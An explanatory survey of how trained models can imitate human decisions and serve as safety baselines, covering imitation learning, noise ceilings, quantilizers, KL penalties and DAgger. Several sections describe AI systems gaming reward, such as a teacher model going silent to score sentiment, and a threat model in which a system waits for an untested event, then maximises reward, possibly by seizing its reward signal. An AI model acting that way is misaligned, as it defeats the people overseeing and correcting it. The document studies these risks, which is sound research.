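# Whether trained models can approximate human decision processes and serve as baseline agents

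## What it means for a model to stand in for a human decision-maker

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. One of the simplest proposals is a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called such a system a "copycat".

The main attraction of a model that copies a human decision-maker is safety. Much of the worry about powerful AI concerns a system that finds an effective but terrible way of reaching its goal, one that no person would have been willing to carry out. Christiano wrote that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. He went on to judge the idea seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot reproduce a person's performance exactly may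 end up with a bad approximation to it.

Because the user is not a machine, it is unclear what she would do "in the AI's situation". Christiano addresses this by imagining that she operates the machine by remote control. She pursues her own goals by sending commands in the same format as the AI's outputs, and the AI learns to predict those commands from its own sensor readings. She may know things that the sensors don't detect, so the AI can only predict her commands as well as its readings allow. Where a person would control the machine poorly, Christiano suggests that a simpler AI help her, and that the AI being trained imitate the two of them working together.

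The copycat learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A policy need not be deliberate, so a person who usually takes the stairs has a policy about stairs. Other proposals have a different, stronger system act, and use the model of the human as a baseline agent, a reference to compare that system with or keep it close to. Both acting in the user's place and serving as a reference require a model whose policy resembles a person's.

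### What kinds of model could do this

The most direct candidate is a neural network trained by imitation learning. Engineers record the situations a person faced and the actions she took, then adjust the network until it gives those actions high probability. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a system learns its policy from the outcomes of its own interactions with an environment. Imitation is more widespread than the name suggests. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

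Language models are a less direct candidate. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well involves predicting much of what people say and choose. A researcher can use a base model as a stand-in by describing a situation in words and reading off the probability the model gives to each possible response, though these probabilities need not match how any particular person would respond.

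The chatbots that most people know are post-trained models, which are base models trained further to be useful assistants. They are slightly worse than base models at standing in for human decision-makers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from three families on a large collection of psychology experiments, and the base version predicted people's responses better in almost every direct comparison. They suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite the heuristics and biases that shape what people do.

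Further training can also bring a language model closer to human decision-making. Researchers can train it on records of human choices, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did in *Centaur* with transcripts of 160 experiments. This method shares something with each of the other two, since the model starts with what it learned from text and then learns from recorded decisions.

### Three grades of match

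Suppose a clerk at a shop decides which customers get refunds, and a model has been trained on two years of her decisions. Calling the model a good copy of her could mean several things.

The least demanding standard is behavioural match on familiar cases, which means that the model gives the same probabilities to refunding and refusing as she does on the kinds of claims she has been handling all along. If the claims were repetitive enough, a long table of past claims and their outcomes would meet this standard.

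A stricter standard is that the model responds as the clerk does when conditions change. Suppose the shop has always refunded items under $50 without a receipt, and now lowers the limit to $30. The clerk reads the notice and refuses to refund a $40 kettle without a receipt. The model may have learned only that items under $50 get refunds, a rule that fit all two years of records because the limit never changed. It would then wrongly approve the refund. Claims made under the new limit are out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data.

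Process match is stricter still, requiring the model to reach its actions by steps that correspond to the person's. The clerk looks for a receipt, checks the price against the current limit, and perhaps is more lenient if she knows the customer. A model that matched her process would contain something corresponding to each of these steps, but would not need anything corresponding to her neurons. Cognitive science has had terms for the difference between matching outputs and matching process for decades. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their programs also match, including their internal states.

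A model that matches the clerk's decision process should also agree with her in new conditions. If it checks the limit as she does, its answers will change when the limit changes. But agreement in new conditions doesn't prove process match, since a model might follow every change in her behaviour through a quite different process. This makes process match hard to establish. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that in psychology, rival programs can produce the same behaviour, so any evidence favouring one of them has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output.

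### Measuring behavioural match

Behaviour is easier to score. Suppose the clerk decided the same borderline claim many times, granting a refund in 80% of repeats and refusing it in the rest. Without other information about each occasion, the best a model can do is assign a probability of 80% to a refund.

Researchers usually measure how closely a model matches human decisions with the negative log-likelihood. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over the recorded decisions. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. An action to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the score, while an action with a probability near 0 adds a great deal. When a response has several tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time), researchers add up the values for its tokens,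 as *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes.

If a model gives A the probability q, its average score on the clerk is −(0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)). Some values:

| Probability the model gives to A | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | Excess over the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 70% | 0.526 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
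| 90% | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 |

No model can average below 0.500 here. The model at 99% correctly identifies what the clerk usually does but still scores worse than a coin flip, because one time in five she does what it rated as very unlikely. Counting how often the action a model rates most likely matches the person's would hide this, because the models at 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% would all score the same.

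The last column is the KL divergence between the clerk's policy and the model's, which is the extra negative log-likelihood from using one distribution to predict draws from another. Its value depends on which distribution is used to predict the other. If a model always picks A, the divergence from using it to predict the clerk is infinite, because she sometimes picks B and the model gives B no probability. Using the clerk's probabilities to predict the model gives a divergence of only 0.223 nats (minus the logarithm of 0.8), because the model only does what she often does. The copycat's slogan is closer to this second comparison, in which a model can score well by avoiding everything a person wouldn't do, even if it is a poor likeness of her.

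The noise ceiling for this claim is 0.500, which is the lowest achievable score because lower scores mean better predictions on this scale. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) defines a noise ceiling as an estimate of the best achievable prediction given the irreducible randomness in people's responses. A raw score is hard to interpret without this estimate. A model that scores 0.526 has almost nothing left to learn about the clerk, but the same score would be very poor for predicting a person who always made the same choice.

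Real people waver about this much. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, participants who faced the same choice between two options twice gave the same answer 80.48% of the time. The comparable figure for the clerk is 68%, not 80%, because it counts how often two of her decisions would match (0.8 × 0.8 for two refunds, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two refusals). Participants in *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated their earlier choice in 70.8% of cases, though the experimenters had picked options between which participants were nearly indifferent. The same paper describes reversal rates of up to one third as common in the literature, so the clerk's rate of 32% is near the top of the common range.

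Estimating the ceiling takes many observations of the same situation. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates it with a lookup table that records the best prediction of what people did in each distinct situation in a large data set. The paper defines a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the theory delivers. If the naive guess is a coin flip, the model at 70% is about 87% complete. On the paper's own data, scored with different measures of error, a leading theory of choice under risk was 95% complete, and the best model of how people try to produce random sequences was 24% complete.

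Fudenberg and colleagues also stress that the best achievable prediction depends on which features the model receives. Suppose the clerk grants the borderline claim every morning and 60% of the time in the afternoon, with equal numbers of morning and afternoon decisions. The limit is 0.500 nats for a model without the time of day and 0.337 for a model with it. Part of the apparent randomness had an unrecorded cause, so a model at the noise ceiling may still leave out something that regularly affects the person's decisions.

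### Which match a baseline needs

Training rewards matching human behaviour on familiar cases, and most tests measure the same thing, but a good match there is a poor guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar cases. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen small language models on the same records of human choices used to train Centaur. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models that they could compare most fairly scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, where lower is better. On eighteen experiments from outside the training data, the same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033. The gap between the best and worst model grew from about 0.03 nats to about 0.24, and the scores on familiar experiments gave little indication that it would. The higher scores do not by themselves show that the models got worse, since the new experiments may have a different noise ceiling.

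A baseline agent seems to need at least to match a person's decisions when conditions change. Holding a stronger system close to a model of a person is meant to constrain it in situations where nobody has checked what it will do, and people probably won't have two years of records for those situations.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that stands in for a human must match the human's decision process as well as their behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that behaviour is what counts. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A model that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from any person. On their view, training a model to be indistinguishable from humans pushes it towards a safe target,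 and anyone who predicts disaster should explain carefully how that training would fail.

Krueger (2019) suggests in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn some approximation to a planning process when it imitates people, because human decisions come at least partly from planning. But we should not expect the approximation to be exact. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might infer a planner without that limit. Krueger is tentative about this and allows that mistakes in the imitation may be relatively harmless.

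Both positions allow that a model which behaved like a person in every situation would serve as a baseline, whatever its internal workings. The main question is how far a close match in tested cases justifies expecting one in untested cases. It is a reason to expect one if the model's internal steps correspond to the person's, but if they don't, or if nobody knows, the expectation needs other support. Oh and Gobet do not claim that models of their kind match human processes; in their words, such models "commit to no mechanism". Anyone who wanted to use one as a baseline would have to test how it behaves in new conditions.

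## What a human baseline is for, and how exact it must be

How accurate a model of a person must be depends on what a designer does with it. The simplest use is to let the model act in the person's place. A designer can also use the model to generate many actions the person might take and carry out one that scores well, or train another system to seek a high score while penalising it for straying from the model. These last two methods can achieve more than letting the model act directly, but they can also multiply the model's errors.

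### Letting the copy act

A copy of someone who is bad at a task will be bad at it too, so Christiano suggests copying a person who has an AI's help. In the example in *Against mimicry*, the helper AI performs a robot's basic motions, and a second AI, trained on the joint work, learns to combine them into a complex task. The second AI may then be able to do tasks that the person couldn't do alone.

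*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes a similar target for language models, which is to predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. The hope is that this ties the model's behaviour to what people do and leaves less room for dangerous behaviour. Data for this target is harder to collect, because an engineer can record what an assisted person does but can't observe the essay a user would have written with another week without giving her that week.

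Help doesn't remove the mismatch between what people and machines can do. Christiano imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as she does. Suppose the designer measures the KL divergence from using her behaviour to predict the robot's. If the robot always fails, the divergence is 3.0 nats (minus the logarithm of 0.05). If it has any chance of stacking the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because she never does that. The closest imitation is therefore a robot that fails every time, even though the designer wants one that succeeds slowly.

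Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Maximising brings back the danger that copying was supposed to avoid, so other proposals are meant to limit the maximising.

### Selecting from what a person might do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer picks its action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, which might be a model of what a human would do. Suppose the model gives 1,000 equally likely plans for raising money for a hospital, and a score estimates how much each would raise. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten best plans. A maximiser would search every possible plan for the highest score, including fraud that no fundraiser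 would consider.

The quantilizer's safety guarantee takes three steps to derive. In these steps, base(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and P(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

1. Sort the actions from the highest score to the lowest, and keep them until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would overshoot q, keep only part of its probability.
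2. Divide the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1. An action kept whole now has probability base(a)/q, the partly kept one has less, and the discarded ones have none. So P(a) ≤ base(a)/q for every action.
3. Add this up over the actions in any set A. The result is P(A) ≤ base(A)/q.

The score doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds even if disasters score highest. The same steps give a bound on expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, gives the expected cost of a quantilizer as at most ten times that of the base distribution with q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times with q = 0.01. No other strategy with the same bound on cost gets a better score, because if no action's probability may exceed base(a)/q, the best policy gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as that limit allows until none is left.

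The guarantee weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks six actions in a row, each choice can multiply an action's probability by ten, and a sequence that a person would follow one time in a million could become certain. Selecting among whole plans avoids this, but the model then has to predict whole plans.

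*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model many times and keeping the best output. The best of 100 samples falls in a set A with probability at most 100 × base(A), the same bound as for q = 0.01. But this takes 100 times as much computation to get something the model would have produced about one time in a hundred anyway. The post also warns that unlikely samples may not imitate a human at all. Asked for the work of an extraordinary biologist, a language model might produce the work of a deceptive AI posing as one.

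Carey (2019) tested the idea in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, using records of people playing three computer games, each with a misleading score. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded moving to the right, and a system that maximised it stayed on the right-hand hill. In Video Pinball, the score counted points won by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. Carey trained each quantilizer to copy only the best-scoring part of the human play.

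The quantilizers did better at the intended task than the maximisers in all three games, but they did not reliably beat a plain copy of the human play. In Hopper, where the system controls a jumping robot, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the copy, though 1% of the 3,835 recordings is only about 38. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copy. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, but it covers an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a sample of play.

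Carey also worked out that the guarantee fails without a limit on how much good the score can leave out. People's ordinary actions may have unmeasured benefits that make up for their unmeasured harms, and selecting on the score could discard the benefits and keep the harms. Without that limit, only a plain copy has a guarantee.

### Penalising departures from the baseline

A softer constraint is common in training language models. The system maximises

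expected score − β × KL(π‖base),

where π is its policy and β sets the price of departing from the baseline. The KL divergence here is the one from using the baseline's probabilities to predict the system's actions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory and points out that with β = 0 it makes no reference to the baseline at all. The best policy is

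π*(a) = base(a) × exp(score(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of base(a) × exp(score(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the baseline as the prior and exp(score/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the solution is the same whether the score comes from human preferences or from checking answers.

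An action with zero probability under the baseline keeps zero probability, but a rare action can become likely if it scores high enough. Suppose a disastrous act has a baseline probability of one in a million and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. With β = 1, its probability rises less than threefold. With β = 0.1 it rises to 2.2%, and with β = 0.05 to 99.8%. A quantilizer never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q, but here the multiplier depends on how high the score can go.

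*renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that the two methods belong to one family. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the system's probabilities and the baseline's. If the designer penalises the largest ratio instead of the average, the best policy is a quantilizer. The post also describes a case where neither method works well. A person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the person does, so its imitation of her usually fails, and a quantilizer over that imitation usually fails too. With a KL penalty the system may solve the puzzle, but nothing ensures it does so in a human way.

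Some recent training no longer uses a model of human text as the baseline for the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments on a mathematical language model in which the baseline was the best version so far in training. Penalising departures from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. The same paper gives the β used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as 0.001. If scores run from 0 to 1, the formula then allows a multiplier of e to the power of 1,000, so at the optimum the baseline would restrain only outputs to which it gave practically zero probability. Real training stops well short of the optimum, which may limit the model's departure from the baseline more than the penalty does. The programs that play the board game Diplomacy are closer to the original idea, since their penalty keeps them near human play.

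### How errors in the baseline grow

Suppose people in some situation do something disastrous with probability 1 in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a perfect baseline then does it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If the learned baseline instead puts 0.001 too much probability on disastrous acts, the bound rises to 0.001001/0.01, or about 0.1. The table compares this with the other uses, still assuming that the disaster scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

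| Use of the baseline | Probability of disaster, perfect baseline | Probability of disaster, baseline with 0.001 too much |
|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 (upper bound) | 0.01% | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 96% |

An error of this size barely changes negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of accuracy. If a model copies a person perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise does things no human would do, it gives each action the person takes 0.999 times the right probability. Its negative log-likelihood is then worse by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared on familiar experiments was about thirty times as large.

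A researcher also could not easily find the error by comparing the model's average score with the noise ceiling. For the clerk who grants a borderline refund 80% of the time, it would take about 300,000 decisions to bring the standard error of that score down to 0.001 nats, even if the researcher knew the ceiling exactly.

The KL divergence in the other direction, which measures how poorly the person's probabilities predict the model's actions, is infinite for the same model because the person never does some of what the model does. This would reveal the error, but computing it requires the person's probability for each thing the model does, and records contain only what the person did.

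Testers can look for disasters in the model's own output instead. An act with probability 0.001 shows up at least once in 3,000 samples about 95% of the time, but rarer acts need more efficient methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model produces harmful outputs by sampling from a second model that produces them more often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how likely a misaligned answer could become under some system prompt, even when no prompt in the test set has produced one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe resource consumption in twelve models with as few as 200 evaluations.

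These methods suit this problem better than an average score does, but someone must specify in advance what counts as harmful and which inputs to test. A system that maximises a score may find a kind of harmful act that nobody specified, in a situation that nobody tested.

### Why more records may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that much of the excess probability would remain as an ideal learner saw more human behaviour.

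The first issue is the direction of the KL divergence. Training makes the baseline a good predictor of the person, and the penalty makes it a good predictor of the new system. Neither makes the person's policy a good predictor of the new system, which safety requires. The divergence between the system and the person can be infinite even when the other two divergences are arbitrarily small.

Their main theorem concerns an imitator that reasons perfectly from its evidence. It starts with every hypothesis about the person that a computer program could express, gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates on the records. Suppose its records come from a shop that has never had a power cut. One hypothesis is that the clerk always follows her usual rules, and another is that she follows them until the first power cut and then approves every claim. Both fit the records equally well.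 If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first, and further records from days with power won't reduce that share.

The proof applies this to any event E that hasn't happened yet. For each hypothesis about the person it constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs, and then predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The twin's program is longer by at most

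Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the goal the new system maximises, and v is a target value just below the best achievable. ξ is the probability the imitator gave the history so far, and d is a small constant. The twins together have at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight. So a system can wait for E, switch to pursuing near-maximal reward, and still be within about Δ bits of the imitator. Most of that difference arises once, when the system switches.

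The bound does not depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More experience leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so E must be more complicated, which raises the bound. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

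The theorem shows that a reward-maximising policy can be close to the imitator, but not that such a policy does harm. For the policy to be dangerous, near-maximal reward must also be bad for people, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal, and the system must be capable of finding that strategy. Cohen and Hutter, two of the paper's four authors, argue elsewhere that plain imitation is probably safe, which is compatible with this result because the risk here comes from a second system that optimises against the imitator.

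No one can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a system to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and served as the baseline. They limited the system's total KL divergence from the baseline to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation, instead of applying a penalty.

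With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once both were silent, staying silent used few nats, because Mixtral gives a high probability to continuing a simple pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the untrained baseline the better teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat version and 89% against the 20-nat version.

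A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for the trained system to adopt behaviour that the baseline produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond with repeated silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the system's behaviour was further from real people's than from the baseline's. In longer conversations, which spread the same budget over more words, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

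The experiment is modest evidence for the theory. The silent teacher was annoying rather than dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm one step of the argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal. The results do support the claim that training against a baseline can find simple, non-human behaviour whose probability under the baseline is low, but not low enough to prevent it.

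### A baseline that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses put the chance that the clerk gives a refund at 75%, 80% and 85%. The imitator then refunds with 75% probability, refuses with 15%, and asks the clerk with the remaining 10%. If even one plausible hypothesis assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it.

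As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. The designer can make the set as likely as desired to contain the true description by admitting more hypotheses, but this leads to more requests for help. The requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

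The proposal has not been tested in practice because nobody knows how to compute a usable approximation to the imitator. Several separately trained models could be used in place of the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this when a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same hypothesis. The published version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), still describes the remedy as a theoretical alternative.

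### When the predictor is too good

A quantilizer needs a range of actions to select from, and a very accurate predictor may not supply one. Given enough information about the person and her situation, it might predict a single action with near certainty. If it gives that action a probability of 99.9999%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at least 99.99% of the time, so it will behave almost exactly like a plain copy.

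Suppose a slightly worse predictor gives the person's action a probability of 99.5%, and the other 0.5% reflects flaws in the learning algorithm rather than anything she might do. If those other actions score higher, they make up half of the top 1% that the quantilizer selects from, so it acts on the model's mistakes half the time. The person could add real variety to her actions by choosing at random, but it isn't clear how she should do that.

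One reply is that people often miss a good plan only because it didn't occur to them. The designer could therefore vary small details of the situation, predict what the person would do in each version, and combine the predictions into one distribution. The details might be the order of the options in a list, the temperature of the room, or a few random words the person had just been thinking about. For the clerk whose refunds depend on the time of day, averaging over mornings and afternoons would restore the variety that is partly lost when the model knows the time.

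The designer has to judge which details are incidental to each decision. Changing the temperature is harmless when a person is choosing a fundraising plan, but it makes her choice worse when she is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

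## Learning to copy decisions from recorded behaviour

Direct copying, quantilizers and KL penalties all start from a model of the person, which an engineer usually has to build from records of the person's actions. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation.

### Behavioural cloning

For the shop clerk, each record might list the item, its price, whether the customer had a receipt, and whether the clerk paid. The engineer chooses a class of policies, such as everything that a particular neural network could compute with different settings. The training program then searches that class for the policy with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the records. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write this as

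learned policy = the π in Π that minimises Σ −log π(a | x),

where Π is the class, and the sum covers every recorded situation x and the action a that the person took in it. They point out that this is also the basis of language modelling, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The engineer never has to specify what the clerk wants, which is often harder than recording what she does. But the policy doesn't act during training, so it is trained only on situations that the clerk's decisions led to.

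### How small errors add up

Once a clone is at work, its decisions affect which situations it meets next. If it pays a doubtful claim that the clerk would have refused, the customer may tell friends, and several people may bring similar claims the following week. The records contain no such week because the clerk refused the first claim. The clone therefore has no examples to copy, and its mistakes may attract claims even less like those in the records.

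*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on a clone's losses grows with the square of the task's length, because errors compound in this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) stated the result in terms of mistakes. A clone that errs on a fraction ε of steps in the situations the person meets can make as many as εT² mistakes on average when it carries out a task of T steps by itself.

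With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the worst case is εT², or 10 expected mistakes. If mistakes did not affect later steps, as with 100 unrelated claims, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1. The worst case can arise because ε is an average over the whole task. A clone could have this error rate by going wrong at the first step in 10% of runs and making no other errors on the person's path. If it never recovers, those runs are wrong for all 100 steps, which gives 10 mistakes on average. A clone that also never recovers, but whose errors are spread evenly over the task, makes about 4.9.

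Ross and colleagues saw the problem in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a clone learned from a person's steering on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Recording more laps did not make the clone fall less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from the clone's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the clone learned from a planning program and often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its records didn't cover what to do right next to one.

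### Asking the person about the copy's mistakes

To fill this gap, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The person does the task, and the engineer trains a clone on the records.
2. The clone does the task, and the engineer records the situations it reaches.
3. The person gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
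4. The engineer adds her answers to all the earlier data, trains a new clone, and goes back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the engineer keeps the clone that does best in a separate test. Its expected extra cost is at most uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations that the clones reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the person takes over immediately afterwards. A kart that drifts towards the edge of a wide road loses little, so u is small, and with u = 1, uTε is again 0.1. If a single error can ruin the rest of the task, u is about T and the bound is no better than for plain cloning.

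In the racing game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 data points. The kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after fifteen. DAgger helped much less at reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only one part of the next input, so errors compounded less.

DAgger requires the person being copied to take part throughout training and to judge what she would do in situations she would not have got into. A driver can do this easily enough from a picture of the road. The clerk would have to imagine being several weeks into a wave of fraud that she would have stopped on the first day, and her answers might be a poorer guide to what she would really do.

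### When longer tasks need not be harder

Plain cloning remains the most common kind of imitation learning in practice, despite the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues give a possible explanation, and their simplest result concerns a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation.

The older analysis estimates an error rate per step and then allows for everything that could follow each error. Foster and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. The two runs are identical until the first departure, so this probability is the same whether one follows the demonstrator's path and checks the clone or follows the clone's path and checks the demonstrator. What the clone does afterwards in unfamiliar situations does not affect the probability, because the run already counts as a failure.

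With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected shortfall in payoff is then at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total payoff, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall to about 1% of R, whether each one has ten steps or ten thousand. If the payoff builds up step by step, R grows with the length of the task, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length but not to its square.

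This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. In the worst case above, one run in ten went wrong, and a clone that bad would still make ten mistakes on average. The new result bounds how often a clone's runs go wrong when it has been trained on a given number of demonstrations.

This result depends on conditions that people may not meet. The number of demonstrations needed is independent of the number of steps only if the steps share parameters, as they do when the same network makes every decision. People also waver between options, and Foster and colleagues prove that a random policy is harder to copy than a fixed one. Halving the shortfall can then take four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many. If payoffs also build up step by step, the number needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps. No method of asking the person what to do along the way avoids this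 in general, but asking can help in particular cases, such as when the person's first move is very complicated but the right response to a bad first move is simple.

The most important condition is that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. In the experiments, the demonstrators were neural networks and the clones had the same architecture, so this condition held by design. Clones of a walking figure and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider did no worse on longer runs. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, performance fell as sequences got longer, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex policy. If even the best policy in the class errs at some fixed rate per step, the quadratic growth can return.

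This may be why extra laps didn't help in the racing game. The clone was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is very unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly. In the Mario game, the planner also had access to the game's internal state, which the clone lacked, and hidden causes like this create separate problems. Nobody knows whether a large neural network can represent a given person's policy, so a model of a human may be more like the racing clone than the walking-figure clone.

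### Learning without restarts

These guarantees assume that the learner can restart the task many times. A sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship, and nobody can simulate the client well enough to practise on. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove guarantees for a learner that begins knowing nothing about the person and never gets a restart. The more this learner's leading hypotheses disagree, the more often it asks the person to act. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* later proposed this cautious imitator as a baseline.

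A number α determines which hypotheses count as leading. The learner ranks them by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α = 0.05, the learner keeps the third hypothesis, because 0.09 is about 9% of 0.99, and drops the fourth, because 0.01 is 1% of the total. A smaller α makes the learner more cautious, and it asks more often.

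Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who has three clients. Each request for a restaurant calls for four yes-or-no choices, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and the agent makes them at random with probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves if it becomes clear that the recommendations use the wrong probabilities. The learner started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's policy, one of which was correct. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

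The guarantee also requires the person's policy to be among the hypotheses and to stay in the learner's leading set. The probability that the policy is ever missing from that set is at most α/w, where w is the policy's weight before any data, so α should be much smaller than w. The setting must also be fair, meaning that the world and the person respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the person chose it. This condition fails if, for example, customers argue harder once they know that a machine is deciding.

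Suppose an event has probability p when the person acts alone for t steps. The probability that the event happens under the learner, with the true policy in the leading set throughout, is at most

t²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³,

where s = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³, |A| is the number of actions, and X = t²s/(27p). As p goes to zero, so does the bound, and an event that the person would never bring about stays impossible. But it falls extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only when p is less than about 10^−7,400. For any event that people would ordinarily call unlikely, the bound gives no information.

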